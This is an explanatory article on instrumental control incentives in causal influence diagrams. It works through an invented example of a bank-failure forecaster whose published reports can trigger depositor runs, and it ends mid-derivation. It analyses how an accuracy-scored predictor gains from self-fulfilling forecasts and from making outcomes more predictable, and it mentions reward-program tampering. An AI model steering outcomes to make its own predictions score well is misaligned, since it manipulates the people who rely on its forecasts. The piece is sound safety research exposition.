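# Instrumental control incentives of predictors in causal influence diagrams

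## Causal influence diagrams and the forecaster as a decision-maker

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision, its circumstances, and the quantity that the decision-maker maximises. Roughly, a variable in such a graph has an instrumental control incentive when an optimal decision-maker gains or loses something through its influence on that variable. Researchers in AI safety have applied both ideas to predictors, which are systems that produce only forecasts or answers and are scored on their accuracy. People read a predictor's answers and act on them, and their actions may change the event the answer was about.

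This worry predates causal influence diagrams. Writers on advanced AI long ago proposed building a system that would only answer questions, and according to the wiki entry *Oracle AI*, Nick Bostrom first suggested calling it an oracle. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an Oracle AI as one "that does not act in the world except by answering questions", and they find that even this narrow design is considerably difficult to control. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a pocket calculator as already a superintelligent oracle in a narrow field, and a more general oracle as possibly either a mere tool or a rational agent that can act only by answering. An early forum post, *Dreams of Friendliness*, had argued for taking the agent possibility seriously, because a system that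 answers hard questions well needs the goal of answering them, and that goal leads to subgoals such as acquiring the necessary information.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples of the problem. If a trusted system predicts the price of a stock one week from now, everyone who hears the prediction will trade on it, perhaps enough to make it wrong when it would otherwise have been right. If the system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within the week, the prediction may scare off investors and cause the bankruptcy. The second case is more troubling because a system rewarded for accuracy benefits from self-fulfilling predictions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a later post, argues more broadly that scoring a system on accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable, whether or not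 any single prediction is self-fulfilling.

For a forecaster to have an instrumental control incentive, its score must depend on the outcome and its answer must affect that outcome. One can check both conditions on a causal influence diagram, and neither requires a hidden goal or ill will.

### A bank, its depositors and a forecaster

Suppose that a forecaster publishes a number $q$, its probability that a certain bank will fail within a week. Depositors read the number and run on the bank with probability $q$. After a run the bank fails with probability 0.95, and without a run it fails with probability 0.2. A published report of $q$ therefore gives a failure probability of

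$$0.95q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.75q.$$

Only the report can set off a run, so if nobody reads it the figure is 0.2. The bank is invented, and neither its numbers nor the calculations come from the literature.

Accuracy is difficult here because the forecast itself affects the chance of failure. If a forecaster that knows the bank well announces 0.2, the chance rises to 0.35. If it foresees this and announces 0.35 instead, the chance becomes about 0.46.

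At the end of the week, the forecaster receives a score equal to minus the squared difference between its report and the outcome, which is 1 if the bank has failed and 0 if it has not. This is the Brier score, negated so that higher is better. A report of 0.7 scores −0.09 if the bank fails and −0.49 if it survives.

Forecasters like the Brier score because, in ordinary conditions, it pays to be honest under it. Let $p$ be the true probability of failure, and suppose for now that the report has no effect on it. The expected score of a report $q$ is then

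$$-\left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p).$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ is the penalty for inaccuracy, and it is zero only when $q = p$. The term $p(1-p)$ measures how uncertain the event is, and the report cannot change it. The honest report therefore has a higher expected score than any other. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. If the forecaster seals its report in an envelope, so that $p$ is 0.2, an honest report of 0.2 scores −0.16 on average, a report of 0 scores −0.20, and a report of 0.5 scores −0.25.

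That argument treats $p$ as a constant. Once depositors read the report, $p$ is $0.2 + 0.75q$, so the report also changes the term $p(1-p)$, which the forecaster previously could not affect. The algebra still holds, but it no longer implies that the best report is accurate, and in this example the best report is inaccurate.

### Nodes and arrows

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that it directly affects. The arrows never form a loop. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents, and whatever one can reach from a node by following arrows forward is a descendant of it. The causal reading of the arrows is that an outside interference with a variable can change its descendants but not its ancestors. In the bank example the graph is

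report → run → failure → score, together with report → score.

Two directed paths lead from the report to the score. One is a direct arrow, because the scorer compares the report with the outcome, and the other is longer and exists because depositors read the report. If no depositors read it, the report affects the score only through the direct arrow.

A causal influence diagram is such a graph with its nodes divided into types. The report is a decision node, because the forecaster chooses it. The score is a utility node, which the forecaster maximises (if there are several utility nodes, it maximises their sum). Run and failure are chance nodes, also called structure nodes, which take their values from the way the world works. Arrows into the decision are information links, which show what the forecaster observes before it reports. The bank example as it stands has none. If the forecaster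 first read the bank's accounts, there would be an arrow from accounts to report. The forecaster cannot observe failure before it reports, however, because the report already affects failure and an arrow from failure to report would close a loop.

Influence diagrams were first used to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict the behaviour of systems trained to maximise an objective.

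Much depends on drawing the right graph. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) states that there should be a directed path from one variable to another exactly when interfering with the first could affect the second. How finely to divide the world is a matter of judgement. In the bank example, one could leave out the run and draw a single arrow from report to failure, with failure probability $0.2 + 0.75q$, without changing the forecaster's expected score for any report. Everitt and colleagues in 2019 drew their question-answering system in this coarser way, with one node for the state of the world between answer and reward. The bank example includes the run because somebody could intervene at that point.

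The same paper on safety frameworks shows how data collection determines whether there is an arrow from a system's predictions to its labels. In most supervised learning, where a system learns from examples with correct answers, the system's predictions don't affect the labels. For example, an image classifier's answer doesn't change whether a photograph shows a cat. A stock-price predictor might have identical code, but its predictions can affect its labels if those labels come from the market after traders have seen the predictions.

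### Functions, chance and "what if"

A structural causal influence model adds to the graph a function for every variable except the decision. The function computes the variable's value from its parents and an exogenous variable, which is a random input specific to that variable. The exogenous variables are independent of one another, so a rumour that could both scare depositors and weaken the bank would have to be a separate node in the graph.

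For the bank, two sources of chance will do. Let the depositors have a threshold of nerve, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let them run if the report exceeds it. They then run with probability $q$, as required. Let the bank be in one of three conditions: doomed, with probability 0.2, so that it fails whatever happens; fragile, with probability 0.75, so that it fails only after a run; or sound, with probability 0.05, so that it survives even a run. Doomed and fragile together make up the 0.95. (Other divisions would give the same two failure probabilities, for instance one in which a run occasionally saves a bank by prompting a rescue. The expected scores below do not depend on the choice.)

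The forecaster chooses its report using a policy, a rule that assigns a report to whatever it has observed, possibly with some randomness. If the forecaster observes nothing, the policy is a number or a probability distribution over numbers. If it reads the accounts, the policy specifies a report for each set of accounts it might see. Adding a policy turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model, in which every variable has a function and every event has a probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score, and there may be more than one optimal policy.

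*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* adopts what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, under which we can treat a system as a maximiser if doing so predicts its behaviour well. We can therefore treat a forecaster as choosing a policy without making any claim about its inner life. The score may even be "a kind of fiction" by the time people use the system, because a model with frozen parameters receives no reward but may still act as though it did.

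Once a policy is in place, we can ask what would happen if some variable had a different value. The intervention do(run = 1) replaces the depositors' function with the constant 1, so they run whatever the report. Everything downstream follows as before, and the bank fails with probability 0.95. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Suppose a forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between reports of 0.1 and 0.9. If we observe a run, we can infer with probability 0.9 that the report was the high one. If we cause the run ourselves, we learn nothing about the report, and that probability stays at 0.5. A soft intervention replaces the function with another function rather than a constant. For example, a deposit guarantee that halved the depositors' probability of running would lower the failure probability to $0.2 + 0.375q$.

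$Y$ is the outcome, and $Y_q$ is the value it would take if the report were $q$. $Y_q$ is a potential response, and it has a definite value once chance has determined the depositors' nerve and the bank's condition. In a week when the bank is fragile and the depositors will run at any report above 0.305, $Y_{0.2} = 0$ and $Y_{0.6} = 1$, so the bank would survive a report of 0.2 but fail after a report of 0.6. Across all weeks, $Y_q$ equals 1 with probability $0.2 + 0.75q$.

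The instrumental control incentive needs one further construction. Because the report reaches the score by two routes, one may want to change what travels along one of them and hold the other still. Let $S$ be the score, and suppose that the forecaster's policy is to report 0.2. The nested potential response $S_{Y_{0.6}}$ is the score it would get if the scorer still graded the report of 0.2, but the bank fared as it would have fared had depositors read 0.6. One can picture two copies of the report, one for the depositors and one for the scorer. In the week just described:

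| Depositors read | Scorer grades | Bank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | survives | −0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | fails | −0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | fails | −0.64 |

Only the bottom row is nested. Averaged over all weeks, a forecaster that reports 0.2 has an expected score of −0.25. If the depositors' copy of the report were changed to 0 while the scorer's copy stayed at 0.2, the expected score would be −0.16, and if the depositors' copy were changed to 1, it would be −0.61. The scorer grades the same report in each case, so the difference comes entirely from the report's effect on whether the bank fails.

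### Which variables carry information about which

Influence travels only forward along arrows, but information travels both ways. If a gloomy report makes a run more likely, then a run is also evidence that the report was gloomy. To determine what a forecaster could usefully observe, we need to know when one variable carries information about another, given what is already known. The graphical test for this is called d-separation, and it involves checking every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point.

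We now add two nodes to the bank graph, one for the bank's condition, which until now was a private source of chance, and one for its accounts. The bank's condition affects both its accounts and whether it fails. For now, nobody reads the accounts.

A chain is a sequence such as report → run → failure. The report carries information about failure only through the run. Once we know whether depositors ran, the report adds no further information about failure, so knowing the middle variable blocks the path.

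In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two, as in accounts ← condition → failure. Bad accounts are evidence that a bank will fail, although they don't cause the failure. Knowing the middle variable blocks this path too, so someone who already knows the bank's condition learns nothing more about failure from its accounts.

A collider, where two arrows meet, as in run → failure ← condition, behaves in the opposite way. Whether depositors ran gives no information about the bank's condition as long as the week's outcome is unknown. But if the bank is known to have failed, it must have been doomed if there was no run, whereas the probability that it was doomed is only 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, if there was one. Learning the outcome makes the two independent variables dependent, and learning any descendant of the outcome, such as the score, can do the same.

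In general, a set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor any of its descendants is in the set. Two variables are d-separated when the known variables block every path between them, so a single unblocked path is enough to prevent d-separation. For example, if the forecaster starts reading the accounts, this adds the path condition → accounts → report → run, and the run then carries information about the bank's condition unless the report is also known.

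As Everitt and colleagues recount in the 2019 paper, d-separated variables are independent in every model with the same graph, while variables that are not d-separated are dependent in at least one such model, though perhaps not in the one being studied. Likewise, a graph can rule out an incentive in every model that shares it, but otherwise shows only that the incentive is possible.

### Finitely many reports and a single decision

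Every variable in a structural causal influence model takes finitely many values, but a probability can be any number between 0 and 1. We therefore let the forecaster choose from a fine grid, say 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. (The depositors' threshold then takes one of a hundred equally likely values, 0.005, 0.015 and so on, so the chance of a run is still exactly $q$.) This changes very little. When the report has no effect, the best choice is the grid point nearest the true probability, and some best choice always exists because there are finitely many reports.

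The other assumption, that there is only one decision, is less restrictive than it sounds. Everitt and colleagues note in *Agent Incentives* that a single decision is adequate for supervised learning, for contextual bandits and for the choice of a policy in a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting over many steps. In supervised learning, the system gives one answer to each input, and that answer doesn't affect the next input. Maximizing performance over a thousand examples is therefore equivalent to maximizing expected performance on one drawn at random, with the input as the observation. A contextual bandit repeatedly sees a situation, picks one action and receives a reward for it, and its action doesn't affect which situation comes next. The published bank forecast fits the contextual bandit setting because the report affects the outcome it is scored against. In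 a Markov decision process, actions can affect later steps, but we can treat the choice of the whole policy as a single decision made at the start.

The assumption of a single decision fits less well if this week's report changes next week's question. A forecaster that reports on the same bank every Monday faces a series of linked decisions if its early alarms determine whether the bank survives. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in the fourth post of the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, describe two ways of reducing such a series to one decision. The first holds every report but one to a fixed rule, which is a poor description if the other reports would adapt. The second treats the whole plan of reports as one decision, so we can no longer tell which Monday's report an incentive belongs to. Neither compromise is necessary for one bank and one week.

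## What an optimal forecaster responds to

If nobody publishes the report on the bank, the forecaster cannot affect whether the bank fails, so it has no instrumental control incentive over that outcome. Its best policy is to make its forecast match the probability of failure as closely as its observations allow.

Let the bank's condition now take two values, sound and weak, with equal probability. (These values, also invented, replace the three conditions used earlier, and even a sound bank can now fail.) A sound bank fails within the week with probability 0.1 and a weak one with probability 0.3. A balance sheet shows which it is, and the forecaster reads it before reporting. The graph is

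condition → failure → score ← report, together with condition → balance sheet → report.

### Observations worth having

Without the balance sheet, the forecaster's best report is the average risk, 0.2, and its expected loss (the expected score with the sign reversed) is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With the balance sheet, it reports 0.1 for a sound bank and 0.3 for a weak one, with expected losses of 0.09 and 0.21. These losses average 0.15, so seeing the balance sheet reduces the expected loss by 0.01.

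An observation is material if taking it away lowers the best expected utility that any policy can attain. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues write this as

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}) < \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}),$$

where $\mathcal{V}^*$ is the best attainable expected utility and $\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}$ is the model without the information link from $X$ to the decision $D$. For the balance sheet the two sides are −0.16 and −0.15. Under the Brier score there is a shortcut to the difference, provided that the report has no effect on the outcome. The value of a forecaster's only observation is the variance of the probability it would hold after seeing it. Here that probability is 0.1 or 0.3, each 0.1 from the mean, and the square of 0.1 is 0.01.

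Requisiteness is the graphical counterpart of materiality, which depends on the numbers in the model. An observation is nonrequisite if the decision and the other observations together d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision, and requisite otherwise. Utility nodes that the decision cannot affect don't count, because information about a payment that doesn't depend on the report doesn't help the forecaster choose what to report.

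Suppose that a clerk photocopies the balance sheet and the forecaster receives both sheets. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe how to test by hand whether an observation is requisite. One marks the decision and every observation except the one under test, then starts a walk at the score. When moving against the arrows, the walk may pass through unmarked nodes and may turn forward at any of them. When moving forward, it may also pass through unmarked nodes, and it may turn back against the arrows on reaching a marked node. The observation is requisite if the walk can reach it.

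To test the photocopy, the walk goes back from the score to failure and the condition, then forward to the balance sheet. Because the balance sheet is marked, the walk can only go back to the condition. It never reaches the photocopy, so the photocopy is nonrequisite. When the balance sheet itself is being tested, it is unmarked and the same walk reaches it. The 2019 paper gives an example with the same structure, in which a system recommends a calorie intake from a user's step count and an estimate of walking distance. The estimate comes from the step count alone, so it adds no information.

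Value of information extends materiality to variables that the forecaster does not yet observe. A variable $X$ has value of information if it would be material after adding an information link from $X$ to the decision. This definition applies only to variables that the decision cannot affect, since a link from a descendant of the decision would create a cycle. While the report stays private, the decision cannot affect whether the bank fails, and knowing the outcome in advance would eliminate the remaining loss of 0.15. Once depositors read the report, failure is a descendant of the decision, so the definition no longer applies to it.

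The value of a variable also depends on what the forecaster already sees. Knowing the bank's condition is worth 0.01 to a forecaster with no balance sheet, but adds nothing if the forecaster already has an exact one. Suppose instead that the balance sheet is right nine times in ten, whatever the bank's condition. The probability of failure is then 0.12 after a good balance sheet and 0.28 after a bad one. The balance sheet is worth 0.0064, and learning the condition as well would add the remaining 0.0036.

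Everitt and colleagues prove that a single-decision diagram admits value of information for a non-descendant $X$ of the decision if and only if $X$ is requisite once we add the link from $X$ to the decision. One direction was already known: if $X$ is nonrequisite, it carries no further information about the score for any given report, so it cannot help the forecaster choose a report.

Proving the other direction requires constructing a model in which seeing $X$ raises the attainable utility. The general facts about d-separation are not enough, because a variable can be informative about the score and still be useless for the decision. For example, if the scorer tosses a coin and adds a fixed bonus for heads, a forecaster that sees the coin can predict its score better but has no reason to change its report. Everitt and colleagues say that theirs is the first correct proof. An attempt published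 in 1999 used a criterion that, taken literally, dismisses some useful observations.

For diagrams with several decisions, *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives a complete criterion for value of information when the diagram is soluble, which roughly means that the decisions can be optimised one at a time in a suitable order. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) makes progress on the remaining diagrams but does not reach a complete criterion for them.

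### Changes that would change the report

We get the minimal reduction of a diagram by removing the information links from all nonrequisite observations. In the example of the bank with the photocopy, we keep the link from the balance sheet to the report and remove the one from the photocopy.

We can remove all the nonrequisite links at once. If each of several observations is d-separated from the score given the decision and all the other observations, then together they are d-separated from it given the decision and the observations that remain. Removing all the immaterial observations at once, however, can discard useful information. If the photocopy is exact, the forecaster can do without either sheet alone, so neither is material, but losing both worsens its score by 0.01.

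A policy responds to a variable $X$ if setting $X$ to some value $x$ would change the decision in at least one state $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables:

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

$X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Requiring every optimal policy to respond excludes responses that don't improve the forecast. If the risk of failure given the evidence were exactly 0.205, reports of 0.20 and 0.21 would be equally good, and an optimal forecaster could choose between them by the day of the week. Another optimal forecaster would ignore the day, so the day has no response incentive.

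A single-decision diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to the decision.

In the bank example, such a path runs from the condition through the balance sheet to the report. In a week when the bank is sound, the forecaster reports 0.1. Had the bank been weak, the balance sheet would have shown it and the forecaster would have reported 0.3. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, these are the only optimal reports, so the condition has a response incentive even though the forecaster never observes it directly. The photocopy has no response incentive, because a policy that reads only the original is optimal, and under that policy altering only the photocopy doesn't change the report.

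Users of the forecast want it to respond to the bank's condition. Response incentives can be desirable elsewhere too. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system responding to its shutdown button.

### Why the criterion works

Suppose the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to the decision. To show that $X$ has no response incentive, we only need to find one optimal policy that does not respond to $X$.

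1. Take any optimal policy. Wherever it uses nonrequisite observations, feed it substitute values that could have occurred together with the requisite observations it has made.
2. Given the decision and the requisite observations, the nonrequisite ones carry no information about the utility that the decision can affect. The altered policy therefore does as well as the original, so it too is optimal, and it depends only on requisite observations.
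3. No directed path leads from $X$ to any requisite observation, so an intervention on $X$ changes none of them. The decision stays the same, and this optimal policy does not respond to $X$.

(The published proof uses one set of substitute values throughout, which can fail when the photocopy is exact. The policy may then face a bad original beside a good copy. That combination never occurs, so an optimal policy may prescribe any report for it. Choosing substitutes that fit the requisite observations repairs the argument, and the theorem stands.)

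The proof of the converse constructs, for every graph with such a path, a model in which every optimal policy responds to $X$. In a simple case, a hidden variable $S$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the utility is $S$ times the decision, which can be −1, 0 or 1. The decision-maker observes $W = X \cdot S$, where $X$ is normally 1. The best policy is to copy $W$, which always gives a utility of 1. If we set $X$ to 0, $W is always 0, so the decision carries no information about $S$ and the average utility is 0. Since an optimal policy normally gives a utility of 1, the intervention must change its decision in at least one state.

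When the path from an observation to the utility runs through a collider, the observation is useful only in combination with others, and the construction is more involved. Suppose that $W$ shows a hidden sign $S_0$, a second observation shows only whether $S_0$ equals another hidden sign $S_1$, and the utility is $S_1$ times the decision. Neither observation alone gives information about $S_1$, but together they determine it, so an optimal policy needs both. For longer paths, the proof adds a hidden sign and an observation of this kind for each further collider. When $X$ is the observation, the same construction completes the proof of the value-of-information criterion.

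Another model with the same graph may lack a response incentive. Suppose two auditors inspect the bank separately and each draws up an exact balance sheet. Both sheets are requisite, because in other models with this graph each could contain information the other lacks. In this model the forecaster can ignore either sheet and use the other, so neither has a response incentive. The bank's condition still has one, because changing it changes both sheets. Carey extends the definition to sets of variables, and the two sheets together have a response incentive, since altering both would change every optimal forecaster's report.

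### When accuracy requires an unwanted response

Everitt and colleagues also give an example in which the designers would rather not have the response. A university predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit, and does not want to treat them differently because of race or gender. In this hypothetical population, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the university grade. Gender affects none of these. The predictor sees each applicant's high school and gender but not their race, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction.

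Gender is nonrequisite, so the minimal reduction drops its link to the prediction. High school is requisite, so the path race → high school → prediction remains, and the diagram admits a response incentive on race. If race affects which schools students attend, and students from different schools tend to get different grades, the most accurate prediction for some applicants would have been different had their race been different, even though the predictor never sees race. The university can remove the incentive by withholding high school from the predictor, but the predictions become less accurate if high school is material.

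This response violates counterfactual fairness. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute if, for people with a given value of the attribute and given observations, every decision would have had the same probability had the attribute been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. A policy can be unfair whenever a directed path leads from the attribute to the decision, as one does from gender in this example. But gender has no response incentive, so at least one optimal predictor is counterfactually fair with respect to it.

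### Value of information without a response, and the reverse

Race has no value of information in the original grade example, because it adds no information about the grade once the predictor observes the high school. If the university withholds the high school, the diagram admits value of information for race but no longer admits a response incentive on it. The university still has reason to worry, because an accurate predictor would use any new input that correlated with race.

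The same is true of the bank's condition. Without a balance sheet, the forecaster would gain 0.01 from knowing the condition but cannot respond to it. With an exact balance sheet, the forecaster responds to the condition and would gain nothing more from observing it directly.

Value of information and response incentives differ because a variable can be informative about the outcome without affecting anything the forecaster observes. A variable can also affect an observation without adding any information to it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) introduced response incentives in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* partly because value of information covers variables that a system cannot respond to. For example, a pilot whose altimeter is broken beyond repair would still benefit from knowing the altitude, but this benefit cannot explain how the pilot flies.

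Identifying response incentives also requires the graph's arrows to point from cause to effect. Value of information depends only on which variables are informative about which, so an analyst who drew the arrow from balance sheet to condition, rather than the reverse, would still get it right. But they would get the response incentive wrong, because their graph would have no directed path from the condition to the report. It would imply that rescuing a weak bank leaves its balance sheet unchanged.

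Researchers have used both concepts to judge fairness, with different results. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues considers a university that admits fewer women because women apply to more competitive departments. If the university uses applicants' choice of department only to fill places, it has no incentive to learn their gender. If it uses that choice to shift the gender balance, it may have such an incentive, although gender affects admission along the same path in both cases. Carey and colleagues suggest that a decision problem gives an incentive for unfairness only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. By that standard, the original grade predictor has no incentive to be unfair with respect to race, even though its predictions respond to race. Anyone who objects to that response will find the standard too weak.

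None of these criteria measures how strong an incentive is, as Carey acknowledges. A forecaster that ignores the bank's balance sheet and always reports 0.2 loses only 0.01. If depositors read the report, the forecaster may gain far more by controlling the outcome, and doing so can displace its response to the evidence.

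## Wanting to control the outcome and being able to

A forecaster would score better if it could decide whether the bank failed, since it could then save the bank, report a failure probability of 0 and get a perfect score. But its report can affect the bank only if somebody reads it. A variable has value of control if the decision-maker would gain from being free to set it, but there is an instrumental control incentive only if the decision also affects the variable.

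### Value of control

More exactly, a variable $X$ has value of control if the decision-maker could attain a higher expected utility by choosing the function for $X$ as well as its own policy. Everitt and colleagues give this definition in *Agent Incentives*. With $\mathcal{V}^*$ again standing for the best attainable expected utility and $\mathcal{M}$ for the model, the condition is

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}) < \max_{g^X} \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{g^X}).$$

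Here $g^X$ is the new function for $X$, and $\mathcal{M}_{g^X}$ is the model with $g^X$ in place of the old function. The change is a soft intervention, so $g^X$ can depend only on $X$'s parents and exogenous variable. The left side is the best the decision-maker can do with the world as it is, and the right side is the best it can do if it may also choose $g^X$.

The idea comes from decision analysis. Everitt and colleagues (2019) quote Shachter and Heckerman, who describe value of control as the most a decision-maker should pay "a hypothetical wizard" for control over an uncertain variable.

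Suppose that the forecaster in the original bank example, which observes nothing, seals its report. Its best report is 0.2, with an expected loss of 0.16. If the wizard let it decide whether the bank failed, its loss would be 0, so control of failure is worth 0.16. Control of the run is also valuable. If depositors ran whatever the report, the bank would fail with probability 0.95, and the forecaster could report 0.95 with an expected loss of 0.0475, which is 0.1125 lower than without control. Its score rewards failure no more than survival, so a run helps only by making the outcome easier to predict.

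Control can also be valuable because it improves the decision-maker's information. If a sealed forecast is based on a balance sheet that is right nine times in ten, making the balance sheet exact would reduce the expected loss by 0.0036, but making it show the same thing every week would destroy its value. The definition therefore allows a new function, not only a constant. Everitt and colleagues (2019) make the same point with a fitness tracker. Better firmware would make its step count more accurate, but fixing the count at a single number would never help.

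A variable can be useful to observe without being useful to control. In another version of the fitness example, dirty gym clothes are evidence that the user has exercised, so a system recommending a calorie intake could learn from seeing them. But dirtying the clothes by other means would not make the user fitter, so they have no value of control.

A single-decision diagram admits value of control for a variable $X$, other than the decision, if and only if the diagram's minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. Applying the same test to the full graph would wrongly include variables such as the photocopy of the balance sheet, whose only path to the score begins with a nonrequisite link.

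To prove that the path is necessary, suppose the minimal reduction has no such path, and give $X$ any new function. As in the proof for response incentives, the altered model has an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. Under that policy $X$ has no effect on utility, so we can restore its original function without changing the expected utility. So the decision-maker could have done equally well without the intervention.

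Conversely, when there is a path, $X$ has value of control in some model with the graph. If the path avoids the decision, let $X$ be 0, let each later node on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. Changing $X$ to 1 then raises the utility by 1. If the path goes through the decision, Everitt and colleagues reuse their model with hidden signs but start with $X$ at 0, so the best expected utility is 0. Setting $X$ to 1 raises it to 1.

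### How the concept changed

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues called a positive value of control an "intervention incentive". They considered "control incentive" but rejected it because they wanted incentives to predict behaviour, and an agent can act on an incentive to control something only if it can influence that thing. The word "intervention" instead suggests a change from outside the model.

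Carey and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that, under the definition of an intervention incentive, every chess program has an intervention incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even though it may have no way to do so. Knowing that an immediate win would be useful does not help us predict the program's moves. They therefore defined the control incentive, which applies only when the decision can affect the variable and the variable can affect utility.

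In 2021, *Agent Incentives* renamed this concept the instrumental control incentive. It also returned to the older term "value of control" for what the 2019 paper had called an intervention incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that the word "instrumental" emphasises that the agent controls the variable as a means to its goal, not as a side effect.

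A one-step decision process illustrates the current terms. An agent observes an initial state, acts, and receives a reward that depends on the resulting state. The agent would benefit from controlling either state, but it acts too late to affect the initial one. The initial state therefore has value of control but no instrumental control incentive, while the resulting state has both.

The change of terms can mislead readers of the older work. The 2019 paper considers a question-answering system whose answer nobody reads, and describes the system as having an incentive to influence the world but no ability to do so. In the current terms, the state of the world has value of control for this system but no instrumental control incentive.

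Value of control is still useful for variables that, according to the diagram, the decision cannot affect, because the diagram may be wrong. Everitt and colleagues mention a demonstration that a particular sequence of moves could make the game *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code. Someone modelling a game-playing agent would probably have drawn no arrow from its moves to the program that computes its reward. The reward program would still have had value of control, which would have shown that a missing arrow to it mattered. The same is true of a sealed bank forecast if the clerk who files it might disclose it.

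### The definition, symbol by symbol

Carey and colleagues define the incentive as follows. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is a decision context $o$ with positive probability and some alternative decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid o].$$

The symbols have these meanings:

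- $o$ is one possible set of values for everything that the decision-maker observes before it decides. The bar means that we average only over cases in which it observes those values.
- $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}$ is the expectation when the decision-maker follows it.
- $d$ is any decision open to the decision-maker, including a bad one.
- $X_d$ is the value that $X$ would take if the decision were $d$.
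- $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the total utility if $X$ took that value but the decision was still the one that $\pi^*$ selects.

The left side averages a nested potential response, as in the example with one copy of the report for depositors and another for the scorer. The alternative decision affects utility only through $X$, while the original decision still affects it along every other path.

The inequality needs to hold only for some alternative decision $d$. *Agent Incentives* gives the same inequality but does not state whether it must hold for one $d$ or for all of them. If it had to hold for all of them, no variable could have an incentive, because there is always a deterministic optimal policy, and when $d$ is the decision that policy already makes, $X_d$ equals $X$ and the two sides are equal.

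The inequality also allows an alternative to either raise or lower the utility. An alternative can raise it even though the policy is optimal, because the decision-maker must send the same decision along every route and might do better if it could send different decisions along different routes. For example, a forecaster might prefer that depositors see a lower number than the scorer does.

In statistics, the difference between the two sides is a natural indirect effect, which researchers use to separate the routes by which a cause acts. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, and an online lecture may also help or harm students in other ways. To isolate the effect through attendance, we compare the actual results with those students would have got if the lecture had stayed offline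 but attendance had been what it would have been with the lecture online. There is an instrumental control incentive on attendance if, under every optimal policy, this kind of comparison gives a nonzero difference for some alternative decision in some context.

The definition excludes side effects that don't affect utility. For example, an alarming forecast about a bank might sell newspapers, so every optimal forecaster might increase newspaper sales. If those sales don't affect the forecaster's score, there is no instrumental control incentive on them, however large the increase.

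### A path from the decision through the variable

A single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$:

decision → … → $X$ → … → utility.

If there is no such path, then either no directed path leads from the decision to $X$ or none leads from $X$ to any utility node. In the first case, changing the decision cannot change $X$, so $X_d = X$ in every state of chance, and replacing $X$ with $X_d$ changes nothing. In the second case, forcing $X$ to take another value does not change the utility. Either way, $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} = \mathcal{U}$ in every state of chance, so the two expectations are equal and there is no incentive. This argument does not depend on the policy being optimal, so without such a path even a badly trained forecaster cannot affect its score through $X$.

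If there is a path, we need to find at least one model with the graph in which the incentive exists. Carey and colleagues construct it by copying. They label the nodes on the path

$$D = Z_0 \to Z_1 \to \cdots \to Z_n = U,$$

where $D$ is the decision, $U$ is the utility node at the end of the path and $X$ is one of the $Z_i$. Every variable can be 0 or 1. Each node on the path after the decision copies its predecessor, ignoring any other parents, and every variable off the path is 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. Now let the alternative decision $d$ be 0. Under this alternative $X$ would be 0, every node after $X$ would copy that 0, and the utility would be 0. The two sides of the inequality are therefore 0 and 1, and $X$ has an instrumental control incentive.

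On the bank's graph, the construction gives a model in which the run copies the report, failure copies the run and the score copies failure. The forecaster therefore receives 1 if the bank fails and 0 otherwise, regardless of its accuracy. This model is enough for the proof because the theorem only requires that one such model exist. Determining whether the incentive exists under the Brier score requires a separate calculation.

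The copying model also shows that the instrumental control incentive is not simply value of control with an extra condition, because $X$ has the incentive but no value of control. The decision already sets $X$ to 1, which makes the utility as high as it can be, so the decision-maker would gain nothing from a wizard.

In a graph, a variable other than the decision admits an instrumental control incentive exactly when it is a descendant of the decision and admits value of control. Removing information links never breaks a path from a descendant of the decision to a utility node, because such a path cannot go back through the decision without creating a cycle.

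### The best forecast for the bank

When depositors read the report $q$, the bank fails with probability $0.2 + 0.75q$. The expected loss is therefore

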